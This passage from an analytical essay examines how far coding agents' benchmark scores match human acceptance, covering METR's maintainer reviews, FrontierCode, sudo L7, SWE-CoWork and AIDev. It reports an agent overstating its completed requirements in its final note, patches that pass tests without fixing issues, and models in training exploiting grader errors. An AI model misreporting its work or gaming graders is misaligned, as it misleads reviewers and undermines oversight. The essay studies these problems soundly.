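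The match is loose, because the confidence interval runs from 19% to 57%. The human times are not quite comparable either, because the 1.3 hours is for people who knew the projects, while time horizons use newcomers' times. A newcomer would need longer, so the issues seem to count as tasks of more than 1.3 hours on the time-horizon scale, which makes 38% a rather good result. In a footnote, METR instead suggests that the difference might make the issues easier than benchmark tasks of the same stated length.

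Repair time alone does not explain the slowdown. If an issue would take a developer 78 minutes by hand, and repairing the agent's work takes the average 42 minutes, the developer can spend up to 36 minutes writing the prompt, waiting and reading the result without losing time. To end up 19% slower, the developer would have to spend about 51 minutes on those steps. On these figures, unfinished work explains why AI saved much less time than one would expect from the test scores, but something else must have made developers slower overall.

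The conditions of the trial suggest some possible explanations. Developers mostly worked alongside the AI in a code editor and did not hand over whole issues. Becker and colleagues report that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time prompting for and reading a lot of code that they then discarded. Becker (2025) adds in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* that a developer who gives one part of a job to an AI may have to work out how it did that part before starting on the next, so doing both by hand can be quicker. He suggests that developers could accept code without much checking only if it were right perhaps 95 to 99% of the time, though nobody has measured that threshold.

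The slowdown may no longer hold. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI in a follow-up using tools from late 2025. The uncertainty range included no effect, and many developers had kept tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI.

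## Maintainers review patches that passed SWE-bench Verified

In a larger METR study, published in March 2026, maintainers rather than METR staff reviewed the patches. METR did not tell them who had written each patch, and some were written by humans and had already been merged by the maintainers' projects.

### The patches and the reviewers

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, a documentation generator, and one on pytest, a testing tool. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified: 44 from Sphinx, 32 from scikit-learn and 19 from pytest, by the developer Simon Willison's count. Models pass the tests about as often on these 95 tasks as on the whole benchmark, so the sample does not seem unusually easy or hard. However, it includes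 no tasks from Django, which supplies 231 of the 500 and whose maintainers may be stricter or more lenient.

The AI patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already done with five models. Four of the five are Anthropic's, because Anthropic's models held the top score for most of the benchmark's history.

| Model | Released | Patches that passed the tests | Share of the 95 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
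| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 30 | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51 | 54% |
| Claude 4 Opus | May 2025 | 60 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | September 2025 | 63 | 66% |

The percentages are approximate because METR left out about 2% of Epoch AI's patches, which were corrupted. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 golden patches, a random half of the human solutions.

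METR uploaded each patch as a pull request to a private copy of the project on GitHub, with the code as it was at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed the pull requests in waves. No issue appeared twice in the same wave, but maintainers saw the same issue again in later waves with a patch from a different source, which could have made them harsher or more forgiving. METR found no sign of this. Each later wave changed the chance of acceptance by 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.7, so the effect could easily be zero.

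The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They may still have guessed, since a maintainer could recognise a fix that the project had merged, and an experienced reviewer can learn to spot patterns common in AI-written code.

METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they would in real life, except that they had no test results or linter reports, because continuous integration does not work on such old versions of the code. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also told them to ignore missing tests, and it removed leftover debugging files that nobody had told the agents to delete.

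The maintainer reviewing each patch either accepted it or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. They also estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

### Why a raw 34% becomes 50%

To allow for reviewer noise, METR divides every acceptance rate by the golden baseline of 68%. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the issues, the adjusted rate is

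34% / 68% = 50%

which means that the model did half as well as the human solutions did with the same reviewers. The test scores need no adjustment, because every golden patch passes the tests.

The maintainers rated the golden patches about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and rated around 85% of them at 80% or more. METR infers that some of the disagreement is about taste in the final details. That seems plausible, since the original contributors revised these patches to satisfy their reviewers at the time, and other maintainers may have different preferences.

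Dividing by the baseline assumes that reviewers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they do sometimes accept bad ones, the agents' adjusted rates are too high. Recognizing golden patches would lower those rates, because a maintainer who remembers one will probably be inclined to accept it, which raises the baseline.

The adjustment also doesn't account for revision. The golden patches are final versions, while the agents' patches are first drafts, and nobody measured how many of the human contributors' first drafts these maintainers would have accepted.

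### How far acceptance falls below the test score

Without the adjustment, the share of issues on which maintainers accepted a model's patch was on average 34.9 percentage points lower than the model's test score (standard error 2.2). The adjustment reduces this gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7), which is still far too large to be due to chance.

The headline claim that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches follows from these numbers. The five models passed the tests on an average of about 56% of the issues. Subtracting 34.9 points leaves a raw acceptance rate of about 21%, so the maintainers rejected roughly 62% of the patches that had passed. After the adjustment, the rejected share is a little under half. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts the rejected share at half to two-thirds, depending on the model, which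 matches the unadjusted rates.

METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the golden baseline. With 47 patches, the true baseline could be from about 55% to 81%. Those extremes would put the average gap at roughly 18 or 30 points, so the gap is real at any plausible baseline, but the standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in its size. Mistakenly accepting bad patches matters less. If the reviewers accepted one bad patch in ten, about 47% of the passing patches would have deserved acceptance, compared with 55% if they accepted none.

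METR also tried a looser standard, under which a patch succeeds if it passes the tests and the maintainer rates it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. The unadjusted gap is then 23.8 points, so about a third of the rejected patches that had passed the tests were at least 80% finished. About 85% of the golden patches meet the looser standard, and dividing by that share reduces the gap to around 18 points.

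The gap appears in all three projects, averaging 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. The pytest figure comes from 19 issues and one maintainer, who would have seen only about ten golden patches, so it is hard to tell whether pytest has unusually high standards or this reviewer does.

The calculation assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The maintainers checked 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). Correcting for errors at that rate raises the adjusted acceptance rate by only about two points. But the check was small, and the patches came from a pilot and a later spot check, not a random sample. The true rate could be as high as 19%, which would cut the gap roughly in half. That figure is the far end of the range, but OpenAI's audits found many tests that reject valid solutions,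 which is a reason to take it seriously.

The gap has a larger effect on time horizons than on scores. METR estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 50% time horizon on these tasks is about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, and 8 minutes if it means maintainers accept the patch.

### What the maintainers objected to

The reasons for rejection differ from model to model. Maintainers accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more patches from it that passed the tests without properly resolving the issue. Acceptance barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus. Claude 4 Opus improved by writing working code for issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, but maintainers still rejected that code, only for its quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality.

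GPT-5's weaker code quality did not show up in the test results. It passed the tests on 61 issues, compared with 60 for Claude 4 Opus and 63 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the Java company Azul, pointed out to LeadDev that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. He thinks the tests may have been insufficient where they did reject patches, and that complaints about style come down to the maintainer's opinion. The golden baseline partly supports him, because it shows how often these reviewers object to code their own projects had accepted. But the adjusted figures already account for this disagreement, and the gap remains. Functional errors also explain part of the gap. The audits of passing patches found 11 to 20% were wrong, and if the same was true here, broken code would explain between a quarter and half of the adjusted rejections.

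The remaining objections are mostly about quality, and the study cannot show whether the agents were unable to write better code or had no reason to. METR does not claim that the models have a fundamental limit. It expects better prompts to fix many of these problems but did not test this. The near misses look fixable with one round of review comments, and agents in ordinary use can revise their work after a review, as people do.

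METR lists further limits. The patches come from one benchmark and one agent setup, the issues are old, and the maintainers reviewed without the automated checks they normally have. Their standards may also change as agents write and review more of the code. METR suggests that a future study compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including revisions.

### Whether the gap is widening

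Test scores rose faster than acceptance over the period of the study. A straight line fitted to the five models' test scores rises about 28 percentage points a year, and the line for adjusted acceptance rises about 18. METR puts the difference at 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference is significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%, and the result depends a good deal on which data are used.

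| Data | Average gap in points (standard error) | Yearly widening in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

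The row for leading models includes only those that were state of the art when released, which excludes GPT-5. Without GPT-5, the estimated widening falls by more than half, and is so uncertain that the gap could have been narrowing by 20 points a year. For scikit-learn, the estimate is negative, so the gap seems to have been narrowing there. METR therefore considers the evidence for the trend weak, but the evidence for the size of the gap strong.

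Measuring the trend in percentage points is also a problem, since the gap widens when models pass the tests on more issues, even if maintainers accept the same share of passing patches. For example, if maintainers always accept 57% of passing patches, which is about the adjusted average in this study, a model that passes the tests on 30% of issues has a gap of 13 points, and a model that passes on 66% has a gap of 28 points.

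Test scores rose by 28 points a year. If the share of passing patches that maintainers would accept had stayed at 57%, the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance would have widened by about 12 points a year. METR measured 9.6, so that share seems to have held steady or risen slightly, although the data are too noisy to tell which. If training on tests had been producing more code that passes but is otherwise worse, the share should have fallen. The study shows no sign of this up to September 2025.

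For forecasting, how fast acceptance improves may matter more than the size of the gap. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a two- to tenfold gap closes fast. At that pace, a tenfold gap would close in 10 to 20 months. This argument holds only if acceptance improves about as quickly as the measures behind this doubling time, and five models are too few to establish that.

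### The claim that merge rates stopped rising

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a widely discussed post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. It sets the test scores aside and looks only at the maintainers' decisions. METR had drawn a gently rising line through the five acceptance rates, but the post suggests a single step up towards the end of 2024 and no improvement after that.

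The post compares these descriptions using leave-one-out cross-validation. It removes one model from the data, fits a curve to the other four, predicts the missing model's acceptance rate and squares the error. It does this for each model and averages the squared errors. A lower average means the curve predicts better.

| Curve | Average squared error | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
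| Rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 |
| One step, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 |
| Flat throughout | 0.0100 | 10.0 |

Both curves that are flat after early 2025 fit the data better than the rising line. Entropic Thoughts concludes that the models' programming ability had not improved for over a year.

The square roots in the last column put the error of all three curves at 10 or 11 points. A difference of about one point, averaged over five predictions, is weak evidence for preferring one curve. The flat curve has the smallest error but is also the least believable. It implies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as good as its successors, yet METR saw a large increase from that model to the next, and the post itself describes a step there.

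With five data points, this test tends to favour the simplest curve, so a flat line can score best even when the true trend is upward. Four of the models came out within about seven months of each other in 2025, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the earliest of them. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet is left out, the rising line has to be extended back eight months from a short, noisy stretch of data, so a small error in its slope becomes a large error in the prediction. A flat line avoids this error because its slope is fixed at zero.

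Steady improvement would also have been hard to detect from the 2025 models alone. Each acceptance rate is based on 95 issues, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way after the adjustment. An increase of 18 points a year would have raised acceptance by about 11 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is less than the margin of error. GPT-5, one of the four models in that period, also lowers the later part of the curve because of its weak code quality, which may reflect how OpenAI trained it more than the state of the field.

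The post is right that these data show no clear rise in acceptance between February and September 2025. But its broader conclusion goes well beyond that, because "over a year" includes the months from October 2025 onwards, which the data don't cover, and because acceptance of first drafts on small bug fixes is a narrow measure of programming ability. Between February and September, the number of issues on which the models passed the tests rose from 51 to 63.

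### Models released since September 2025

The newest model in the study is Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and many programmers noticed a large improvement in the models released soon after it. *November Inflection* (2026) describes the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as a turning point, after which its author, a programmer for almost four decades, stopped writing code by hand. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that grades patches against criteria that maintainers wrote. Latent Space (2026) describes a huge acceleration going into December 2025 in one set of FrontierCode results.

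Other programmers were less impressed. Andrei Maxim, a Ruby developer who had used Anthropic's coding agent since May 2025, told LeadDev that it made fewer silly mistakes than before, but that he had not seen code quality double from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Entropic Thoughts adds that people also reported big improvements throughout 2025, which the merge rates did not show. That is a good reason to be cautious about such reports, but the merge rates were too noisy to confirm a moderate improvement even if there was one.

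Repeating the review with newer models would settle much of this. METR's *Notes*, which lists its shorter studies through November 16, 2026, includes no such follow-up. Two other studies cover 2026 models, but neither had maintainers judge patches without knowing their source.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the original benchmark. All four models had the same agent setup and a spending limit of $0.50 per task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 133 and DeepSeek R1 solved 79.

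If one model solves more tasks than another, this could distort a comparison of their code quality, because the additional tasks may be harder and need messier fixes. Sun and colleagues therefore compared each pair of models only on tasks that both had solved, 71 for the Claude pair and 56 for the DeepSeek pair. They ran two programs that scan code for security risks, likely bugs and poor maintainability. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between older and newer models with either program.

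This fits the pattern in the maintainers' reviews up to 2025. As models passed more tests, the share of passing patches that maintainers found acceptable stayed about the same. If that continued, newer models would produce more mergeable work in total, but no better work on the tasks that older models could already do. But one of the two programs found no difference on most tasks, which may only mean that it is insensitive to changes as small as these patches. Neither program can replace a maintainer who knows where in the project a fix belongs.

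Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied real pull requests around a 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5. A US export control directive cut off access on June 12, 2026, and most of the model's users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of these developers on GitHub before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five other model upgrades in 2026, the share changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

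This is only weak evidence that better test scores no longer lead to more accepted work. In a sample of 2,019 of the pull requests, 95% were merged by their authors, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Merge rates also had little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, the developers who went on to switch models got 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days, and 84% of these developers had every one merged. In addition, a patch that a developer spent an hour repairing before merging would count the same as one merged unchanged.

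## Benchmarks that write acceptance criteria into the grade

METR hired four maintainers to review 343 patches, and would have to hire reviewers again to evaluate newer models. A benchmark can avoid this if maintainers write down in advance what they require of a patch, so that programs and AI graders can check any number of attempts against those requirements. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released such a benchmark, FrontierCode, in June 2026 and gave METR's findings as one reason for building it.

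### How FrontierCode grades a patch

The first version has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Lu and colleagues recruited more than 20 maintainers, who wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's rules for testing, formatting and style. It therefore gets more information about what the project expects than the agents in METR's maintainer study, which weren't told to write tests.

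For each task, the maintainer writes a rubric and marks some items as blockers, which a patch must meet before anyone would merge it. The other items cover qualities such as readability and style. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of rubric items it satisfies.

Most of the points that models lose come from missed blockers. In a post on X, Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 passed 57.6% of its attempts on the full set of tasks and scored 53.8%. Its passing patches must therefore have averaged about 93%. Of the 46 points it lost, about 42 came from patches that missed a blocker.

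The grader copies the maintainer's test files into the project, runs them and then removes them. It also runs commands such as the project's build and linter, which must finish without an error.

Then it runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes while the bug is still there doesn't check the fix. A test that always fails would also meet this requirement, so the requirement is useful only if the same tests pass on the agent's new code.

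Scope checks limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. An AI grader can apply finer limits, such as requiring a change to stay within one function.

To avoid tests that are too narrow, like the one that required a helper function named `get_annotation`, Cognition built a tool called mutagent. It uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the application code, until names and error messages match the ones the agent chose. The adapted tests then run as usual. This should remove many false negatives, but the language model could also adapt a test to accept a real error.

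When no program can measure a quality, an AI grader scores the patch against a written instruction, and the score must reach a set threshold.

The maintainers also test their own rubrics. They write a lazy or deliberately wrong solution to see whether it can pass, and then a valid solution unlike the reference, which should pass. They write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out between 0 and 100%.

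### Identical output, failing patch

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the output channel that programs use for diagnostic messages. It then has to use this function for every warning. Some warnings run over several lines, and the rubric requires a particular way of writing them, shown here in shortened form:

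```cpp
// Required by the rubric
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

// Written by Claude Opus 4.8
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place, and any test that compares outputs gives the same result for both. They would behave differently if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file. With Claude Opus 4.8's version, the first line of each warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The model consistently wrote its multi-line warnings this way. The maintainer had made the correct form a blocking requirement, so the patch fails.

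The objection is sound, since the purpose of the task is to handle all warnings in one place. But in an ordinary review the maintainer would leave a comment, the author would fix the lines in a few minutes, and the maintainer would merge the patch. FrontierCode gives it the same zero as a patch that does not compile. Many of the near misses in METR's study, which maintainers rated at least 80% finished, would presumably also have scored zero. The example is weak evidence that the model lacks some ability, because the task description does not explain how to treat the later lines of a warning. One more sentence of explanation would probably have prevented the mistake.

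Output tests are least informative when a change is meant to reorganise code without altering what it does. *SWE Atlas*, another benchmark that combines program checks with rubrics, includes 70 such tasks and grades maintainability as well as function.

### Scores in June and October 2026

Cognition reported the June results for three nested sets of tasks.

| Model | Diamond (50 hardest tasks) | Main (100 hardest) | Extended (all 150) |
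|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond. Because the sets overlap, the hardest 50 tasks lower all three averages. When the tasks are split into non-overlapping thirds by difficulty, Claude Opus 4.8 scores about 13% on the hardest, 55% on the middle and 87% on the easiest. Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time, scores about 4%, 28% and 79%. These figures are approximate because Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning setting, which may differ between sets. Agents usually write mergeable code on the easiest third, though a reader who saw only the Diamond score would think they almost never do.

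The October results do not continue this series. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the first revision gives a score of zero to runs that looked up solutions on the internet. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Cognition published scores for the same eight models on both versions, so readers can see the effect of the new tasks without comparing different generations of models.

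| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.0 if only the number of blockers had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 41% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 35% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 34% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 31% |

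The last column is a rough calculation. Suppose a model has the same chance of meeting each blocker, and meeting one does not affect the others. With 43% more blockers, its pass rate is then the old rate raised to the power of 1.43. Scores are close enough to pass rates for a rough estimate, and for Claude Opus 5.5 the result is

0.546^1.43 = 0.42

Real blockers overlap, so adding more of them would lower scores somewhat less than this.

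The two leading models lost slightly less than the calculation predicts, so a longer list of requirements is enough to explain their lower scores. The other six lost much more, which suggests that they had trouble with the larger changes or the new kinds of requirement. The gap between the first and last models grew from 11 points to 28. SWE-2, one of Cognition's own models, fell from third place to sixth, which is some evidence that the company did not design version 2.0 to favor its own model.

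### Requirements that nobody stated

Many of the new requirements test what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated conditions for a correct solution that an agent could infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, the prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug. In the invented shop from earlier, the issue might mention only receipts, while invoices print 12.5 in the same wrong way. A thorough agent would look for the second bug and fix it.

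Maintainers value this kind of thoroughness, but it is hard to grade fairly. Requiring it goes beyond what the issue describes, as do the wide tests that OpenAI counted as flaws in SWE-bench Verified. The only difference is that the agent could have worked out the thoroughness requirement, and people will disagree about how much an agent should work out. Thoroughness can also conflict with limits on scope. The scikit-learn project asks contributors to leave unrelated lines alone, and some reviewers would prefer a separate pull request for the invoices.

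### Whether a high score means mergeable

Cognition's claim to measure mergeability rests on the maintainers, who know their projects and defined the blockers. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which protects against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking how well the rubrics capture the maintainers' judgment. It does let other model developers run the evaluation. Epoch AI has labelled version 1.1 of FrontierCode "Not enough info".

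Cognition also has commercial ties to the companies whose models it ranks. Silas Alberti, its research head, who co-wrote FrontierCode, praised GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's launch post. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) features him as a satisfied user of Claude Fable 5. Devin runs on models from both companies, so Cognition has little obvious reason to favour one. It may have more reason to argue that coding remains hard, since it sells a product meant to help with coding.

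The benchmark may hold work to a stricter standard than maintainers do. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, up from 60% in version 1.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Cognition says this is because its audits often found subtle errors in the merged changes, including one security vulnerability that it reported to the maintainers. Correcting these errors improves the reference solutions, but if the blockers require the corrections, some changes that maintainers accepted would score zero.

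Cognition could settle this by grading the original merged changes, which would give FrontierCode a golden baseline like METR's. The version 1.0 announcement does not include one. If merged changes passed at the 68% rate METR found with its reviewers, Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5% would be about two-thirds of the human result. The real baseline could be much higher or lower, since some reference solutions may differ from the merged change in ways that do not affect the grade.

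Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode reduces grading errors by 81%, but they describe this in one place as fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. OpenAI found so many of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks broken that even a large improvement on it could leave a noticeable number of wrong grades.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) has released 24 of its 100 tasks in full, which allows more outside checking while keeping the rest secret. It has a similar rule about blockers. Nearly half of the tasks come with extra patches, some valid and some lazy or deliberately deceptive, which the grader must classify correctly. Most of the criteria are programs, and patches can earn partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, well above their scores on FrontierCode 2.0, but the two benchmarks differ in both tasks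 and scoring.

### How often AI graders agree with engineers

FrontierCode relies on AI graders to judge style and design. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) gives a good estimate of how well such graders match people. The benchmark is by Surge AI, a company that supplies human-written data to AI developers. Senior engineers wrote its 60 tasks, 38 of which are set in companies' private code. The AI grader reads and runs the agent's code, and also reads the agent's working record and final report.

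On five tasks, two engineers and three AI models judged the same work against the same rubric items, giving 293 verdicts each. The AI models agreed with the first engineer on 85 to 86% of the verdicts, about as often as the second engineer did (85%).

The comparison has weaknesses. Whenever the three AI models all agreed, both engineers saw the AI verdict before they gave their own. This may have made the engineers more likely to agree with the AI models and with each other. GPT-6 Sol, which grades the benchmark in practice, was not one of the three, although Surge AI judged it about as good in an internal comparison.

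Agreement on single items also does not guarantee agreement on whether a piece of work passes. An attempt at *sudo L7* passes only if it meets every item of the two highest severities, about six per task. If two judges agree on each item 86% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all six only about 40% of the time. Two engineers would do no better. Agreement on passing should be higher, because an attempt with several serious faults fails even if the judges disagree about one of them. Heiner and colleagues do not report how often judges agree on passing, but they compared which of two attempts each judge preferred. Gemini 4 Argon matched the first engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, as did the second engineer, while GPT-6 Astra matched on only 9. The sample is too small to rank the graders, but it suggests that graders can agree with an engineer equally often on single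 items and still differ in overall judgment.

An AI grader's most useful feature may be that it can judge more than the patch. In one task, a charity app user asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, with 267 passing tests, although the app could already split donations and the agent had come across the code that did it. A senior engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what else the user needed. More than half of the items that can fail an attempt on this benchmark concern something other than whether the code works.

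*sudo L7* also covers a newer model than FrontierCode's October table does. As of November 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts and its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 32.2%. Heiner and colleagues calculate that a 20-point difference is larger than chance would explain, even on cautious assumptions. This suggests that agents are getting better at meeting reviewers' standards and not only at passing tests. Part of the improvement may come from how Surge AI chose the tasks. Each is built around a point where some leading model had failed, and a later model is likely to do better on its predecessors' worst cases.

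### Rubrics as training rewards

If AI graders can apply a reviewer's standards, developers could use their grades to train models. In the `price_text` example, a rubric that includes code reuse would give a lower reward to the version that duplicates the invoice function, and training would then make the cleaner solution more common. This might narrow the gap between passing tests and being accepted, which training on tests alone leaves open.

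An all-or-nothing grade is a poor training reward for difficult tasks, because a model that never passes gets zero for every attempt and has nothing to learn from. *sudo L7* therefore also includes a partial-credit score that weights each item by how serious it is. Heiner and colleagues mention that Surge AI has previously used expert rubrics as training rewards, but they report no training results for this benchmark. A convincing test would be to train one copy of a model on test results and another on rubric grades, then have maintainers review patches from both without knowing which model wrote each patch.

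Grader errors do more damage in training than in a benchmark. An occasional false positive barely changes a benchmark score, but a model in training makes so many attempts that it will find the errors that earn a reward, and training then reinforces the behavior that exploits them. Heiner and colleagues cite research showing that AI graders can be biased by the length of an answer and can prefer their own output. A model trained with a grader that gives long answers higher scores would learn to write more, and reviewers already object to verbose code. FrontierCode's maintainers sensibly try to cheat their own rubrics, but a few attempts by a person cannot cover everything a model would try in a long training run.

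Careful rubrics also take a lot of work. At 40 hours per task, a set as large as the 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks mentioned earlier would take about 90,000 hours, or some 45 years of full-time work. Some of FrontierCode's checks are much easier to apply to existing tasks, because running the agent's tests on the old code or running the project's linter doesn't require a maintainer. Rewards based on these checks could probably improve tests and formatting soon. Rewarding designs that fit the project is harder, because the relevant criteria differ for every task.

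### Partial work and finished assignments

Rubrics spell out what a reviewer wants, but in a company the agent may first have to find out what colleagues want. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues and gave them 101 assignments, each in a different real project. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours. The requirements are spread across documents, old chats and an average of six colleagues. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average.

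An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for new behaviour but completed only 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. The best of the other nine models passed 39.1% and completed one.

Both scores come from automated tests of the same code. They differ by about 55 points because only the average gives credit for half-finished assignments. If an agent had done 63% of the assignments perfectly and failed every test in the rest, both scores would be 63%. The low completion rate shows that the failures are spread over nearly all the assignments. No person reviewed the work, so the difference does not measure a gap between automated tests and human acceptance.

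Such a large difference is unsurprising when an assignment has many parts. Suppose an agent gets each part right 63% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes an assignment with five parts about 10% of the time, and one with six parts about 6% of the time:

0.63^5 = 0.10 and 0.63^6 = 0.06

So if each part has a 63% chance of passing, five or six independent parts are enough to lower the chance of passing all of them to roughly 8%, even if agents have no special difficulty finishing work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), in which agents keep building on their own code, has the same pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but completed every step in only 18.5% of its runs, about the rate expected for three independent steps.

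The scoring rule does not explain everything, though. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, it passed about 79% of the tests. If each assignment had five or six independent parts, its completion rate should have risen to about 28%, but it still completed exactly 8 assignments. Something in almost every assignment must have kept failing even when the agent had all the requirements.

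Two explanations fit the unchanged completion rate. Agents may leave hard parts unfinished. Of Claude Opus 5.5's failed tests that the researchers could match to a requirement, 56% involved a requirement the agent knew, and in 49 runs it stopped with work still unfinished. The tests may also be unfair. With thousands of lines of new code per assignment, a single test that demands an unstated detail would make completion impossible, and the audits of older benchmarks found many such tests.

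The experiment with full requirements helps separate failures caused by agents' limits from failures caused by how people ask them. GPT-6 Astra failed about 37% of the tests when it had to collect the requirements itself and about 21% when it had them all, so missing information accounts for roughly two-fifths of its failures. Lei et al. found that Claude Opus 5.5 usually asked the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of 450 cases, it never followed up after a colleague asked it to wait. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues, and real people might have shared more or less information.

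The agent's final note can mislead the person who receives the work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. A reviewer would therefore have to check every requirement, including those the agent reported as done.

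## Agent pull requests in open-source projects and companies

In real projects, people merge most of the pull requests that agents write, while METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. These findings can both be true because a merge in an ordinary project is much easier to get than an acceptance from METR's reviewers, who did not choose the tasks and did not know who had written each patch.

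### Merge rates in the AIDev dataset

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 of them, from 116,211 projects and five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The data end on August 1, 2025. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark and a rough sign of popularity), because it includes comments, reviews and later edits.

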